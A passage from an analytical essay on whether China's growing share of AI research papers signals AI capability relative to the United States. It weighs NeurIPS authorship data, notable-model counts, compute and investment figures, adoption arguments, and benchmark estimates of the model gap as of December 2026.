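More recent figures come from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences and a closer match to deep learning than the broad AI databases. *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Ma and Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), found that 41% of authors at the 2025 conference worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, 27% worked in China and 46% in the United States.

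These are shares of authors rather than papers. A paper with eight authors in Beijing and one in Boston adds eight to China's total and one to the American total, whereas whole counting would give each country one paper. If Chinese teams are larger, China's share of authors will be higher than its share of papers.

The United States again lost share while its number of authors appears to have grown. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 (MacroPolo, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, 2023) and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, the number working in the United States rose by about 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

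The sampling also changed between the two editions. For 2025, Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. The sample for 2019 had 675 researchers, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). With a random sample of that size, a share of 46% would have a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points. Despite the larger sample, the 2025 shares would be biased if the AI tools found authors in some countries more easily than in others.

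Other work on the same conference supports the general picture. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of all the accepted papers, found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for a substantial share of the authorships. According to data from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the presenting researchers began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

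China's gain partly reflects more researchers staying in the country. Among authors with a first degree from a Chinese university, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. In the sample, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from migration, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

India's publications have grown rapidly, but its share of top researchers at NeurIPS fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution made the ranking of leading institutions in either year. Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work, but ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of that ranking.

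## Does a larger share of papers mean more capable AI?

China's shares of highly cited papers and conference authors rose in the same years that its AI models came close to matching American ones. This fits Hung's view that publication share is a leading indicator because later technology builds on the knowledge in papers. But he does not say how many years it leads by, so the claim is hard to test.

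Hiring is one plausible link between a country's share of papers and the capability of its AI models. Hung cites a 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. A country with many such researchers has more people who can train advanced models.

The timing also fits. China overtook the United States in NeurIPS authors between 2022 and 2025. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. But much else changed in China over those years, so two trends in one country can't show that one caused the other. Comparing several countries is a better test.

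### Papers and notable models

Stanford HAI reports how many "notable models" each country releases. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. In 2025 the United States released 50, China 30, South Korea 5 and Europe 2. HAI's chart, which covers only selected countries, has none for India.

Europe and India each had a larger share of the world's AI publications in 2024 than the United States, though India's lead was too small to mean much. In 2025, the United States released 6.9 notable models for each percentage point of its 2024 share, compared with 1.7 for China and 0.2 for Europe.

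A longer delay between papers and models does not explain why Europe released so few notable models. In Hung's series, the EU's share of papers was at least 93% of the American share in every fifth year from 2000, and about one and a half times as large in 2010 and 2015. Whether the delay is five years or fifteen, Europe should have released far more than two models. South Korea had 3% of the world's AI papers in 2025, a fifth of the combined share of the EU and Britain, but released more notable models than all of Europe.

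Counts of highly cited papers are a somewhat better guide to capability. The United States and China have the most papers in HAI's annual list of the 100 most cited, and they also release the most notable models. Below these two, the rankings for papers and models differ. Australia had 14 of the top 100 papers of 2024 but does not appear in HAI's chart of notable models.

The number of notable models is only a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI judges which models are notable, and a country with 50 of them does not necessarily have the best one. The count also depends partly on papers, since HAI credits a model to a country if an author of the paper introducing it works there. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 to 2.

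### Who builds the models

Companies build almost all notable models, while universities write most of the papers. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), and academic institutions produced one without a company's involvement. Among 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, 11.5% came from companies and 68.1% from academic institutions.

A country can rank high in models because of a few companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 models. LG AI Research, part of a South Korean company, released four, probably most of South Korea's five. A country's share of papers, by contrast, includes work from all its universities, institutes and companies.

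The number of industry papers among HAI's 100 most-cited has also fallen, from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. These counts seem to include only papers that companies wrote without outside partners, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024. They therefore miss some of the influential research that companies contribute to.

The leading laboratories also disclose less about their models than they used to. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as with no training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training time or amount of training data for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on such disclosures, fell from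 58 points to 40 in a year, Lynch reports.

The American publication share is falling while the country remains commercially dominant. Hung argues that this is because researchers have moved to company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. His explanation weakens his case for publication share as a leading indicator, because the same move can lower a country's share of papers while strengthening its AI industry.

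But unpublished company papers probably account for little of the difference in volume. Companies wrote about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024. If they had published twice as many, the American share would have risen from 7.3% to about 9%, still below Europe's and about half of China's. A larger problem is that a count gives every paper the same weight, when one unpublished method for training a leading model may matter more than thousands of published papers.

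### Computing power and money

Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, or compute, which paper counts don't measure. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The cooling equipment shows roughly how much heat the computers can give off, and therefore how much power they can use. Cottier and Bye estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them already running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contain.

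The result was computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for that site is right. Two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is not an unusually weak choice for the comparison.

The largest data centre may not be typical of a country, and the gap looks smaller in national totals:

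- According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of it through 2025.
- Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But they measured electrical capacity, including data centres that nobody built for AI, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

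The financial gap between the United States and China is also wide. Lynch reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the government provides through state investment funds. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

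Neither compute nor money predicts the quality of models exactly. Chinese models are much closer to the leading ones than China's compute and spending would suggest, so Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip or learning from what the leaders have already done. Skilled researchers help with both, so papers could still be a useful sign of China's ability to keep up.

### Does adoption matter more?

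In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to judging countries by innovation at all. Ding argues that top-cited papers and start-up investment make China look stronger than it is because they don't show how widely its businesses use AI.

The argument starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can improve many industries, as electricity did. Ding's historical research suggests that countries gain most from such technologies by spreading them through the economy, whether or not they invented them. In Ding's account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because its manufacturers adopted machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although it did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity or chemicals.

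Ding gives evidence that China is slow to spread new technology. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. Ding also points to censorship rules that make chatbots harder to release, and to weak links between universities and companies. The evidence for the weak links is a count of papers. From 2015 to 2019, the United States had more than twice as many AI publications written jointly by academic and company researchers as China did.

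Much of this evidence is old or concerns earlier technologies, and some newer figures suggest the opposite. Lynch reports that China leads the world in installing industrial robots, although Ding had included robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users. The United States ranks only 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population.

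These figures don't settle the matter, because Ding is mainly concerned with serious use by businesses, and monthly users may only be experimenting. The low revenue of Chinese AI companies fits Ding's view, but it may partly reflect lower prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

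The best reply to Ding is that Chinese laboratories can build models close to the best in the world even if Chinese businesses are slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption may mean that China gains less economic growth from AI. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat papers as a measure of future economic power, but a weaker reason to doubt that they reflect technical skill.

### The model gap in December 2026

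The best public Chinese models are now a few months behind the best American ones. One recent estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It uses the Progress Index, which combines scores from several tests and is produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

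On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts Kimi about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This is also an estimate of the gap between China and the United States, as long as no Chinese company has a closed model better than Kimi. It covers only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

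The number of days also depends on which release date is used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. Moonshot had already offered the model through its own service on 23 October, which would make the initial gap 52 days. scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear in steps. There may therefore be no earlier model with exactly the same score. An analyst can choose the next model above or below, or fit smooth lines to the scores, and each choice gives a different gap.

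Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests in its Capabilities Index, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the start of 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private tests |
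| Lynch | March 2026 | Best Chinese model behind best American one | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model behind closed ones | 93 days |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because their developers prepare for the published questions. Which country has led also depends on the test. Every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but Lynch reports that Chinese and American models have traded first place several times since early 2025.

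The AI Index's figure of 2.7% is how far Anthropic's best model leads the best Chinese one in a performance ranking. Such a percentage depends on the ranking's scale. If one model scores 1,027 and another 1,000, the lead is 2.7%, but adding 1,000 points to both scores would halve it without changing either model. So Claude Fable 5.2's lead of about 9% over Kimi on the Progress Index doesn't mean that the gap has tripled since March.

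A single release can also change the gap between leading models. In October, Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

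Analysts can't work out a gap in months or percent from paper shares alone. A paper share covers a whole country's output for a year, while these gaps compare a few of the best models. To estimate the gap from the share, an analyst would also need to know how much a country's research improves its best models, how much compute those models use and how fast the leaders are advancing. On the Progress Index, for example, Kimi was 31 points or 93 days behind. If the leaders had advanced twice as fast, a 31-point gap would have equaled about 46 days.

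A country with a larger share of papers can have less capable models. China had more than twice as many AI publications as the United States in 2024, yet its best models are behind. Paper share and model capability don't reliably rise and fall together either. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, but China's share of papers kept rising that year in Hung's series.

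CSET's ETO warns users not to rely on its publication data alone to decide which country is ahead. The data leaves out unpublished commercial and military research, and ETO cannot know how much of it exists. ETO adds that a fair comparison would also have to consider how well countries commercialise, use and govern new technology.
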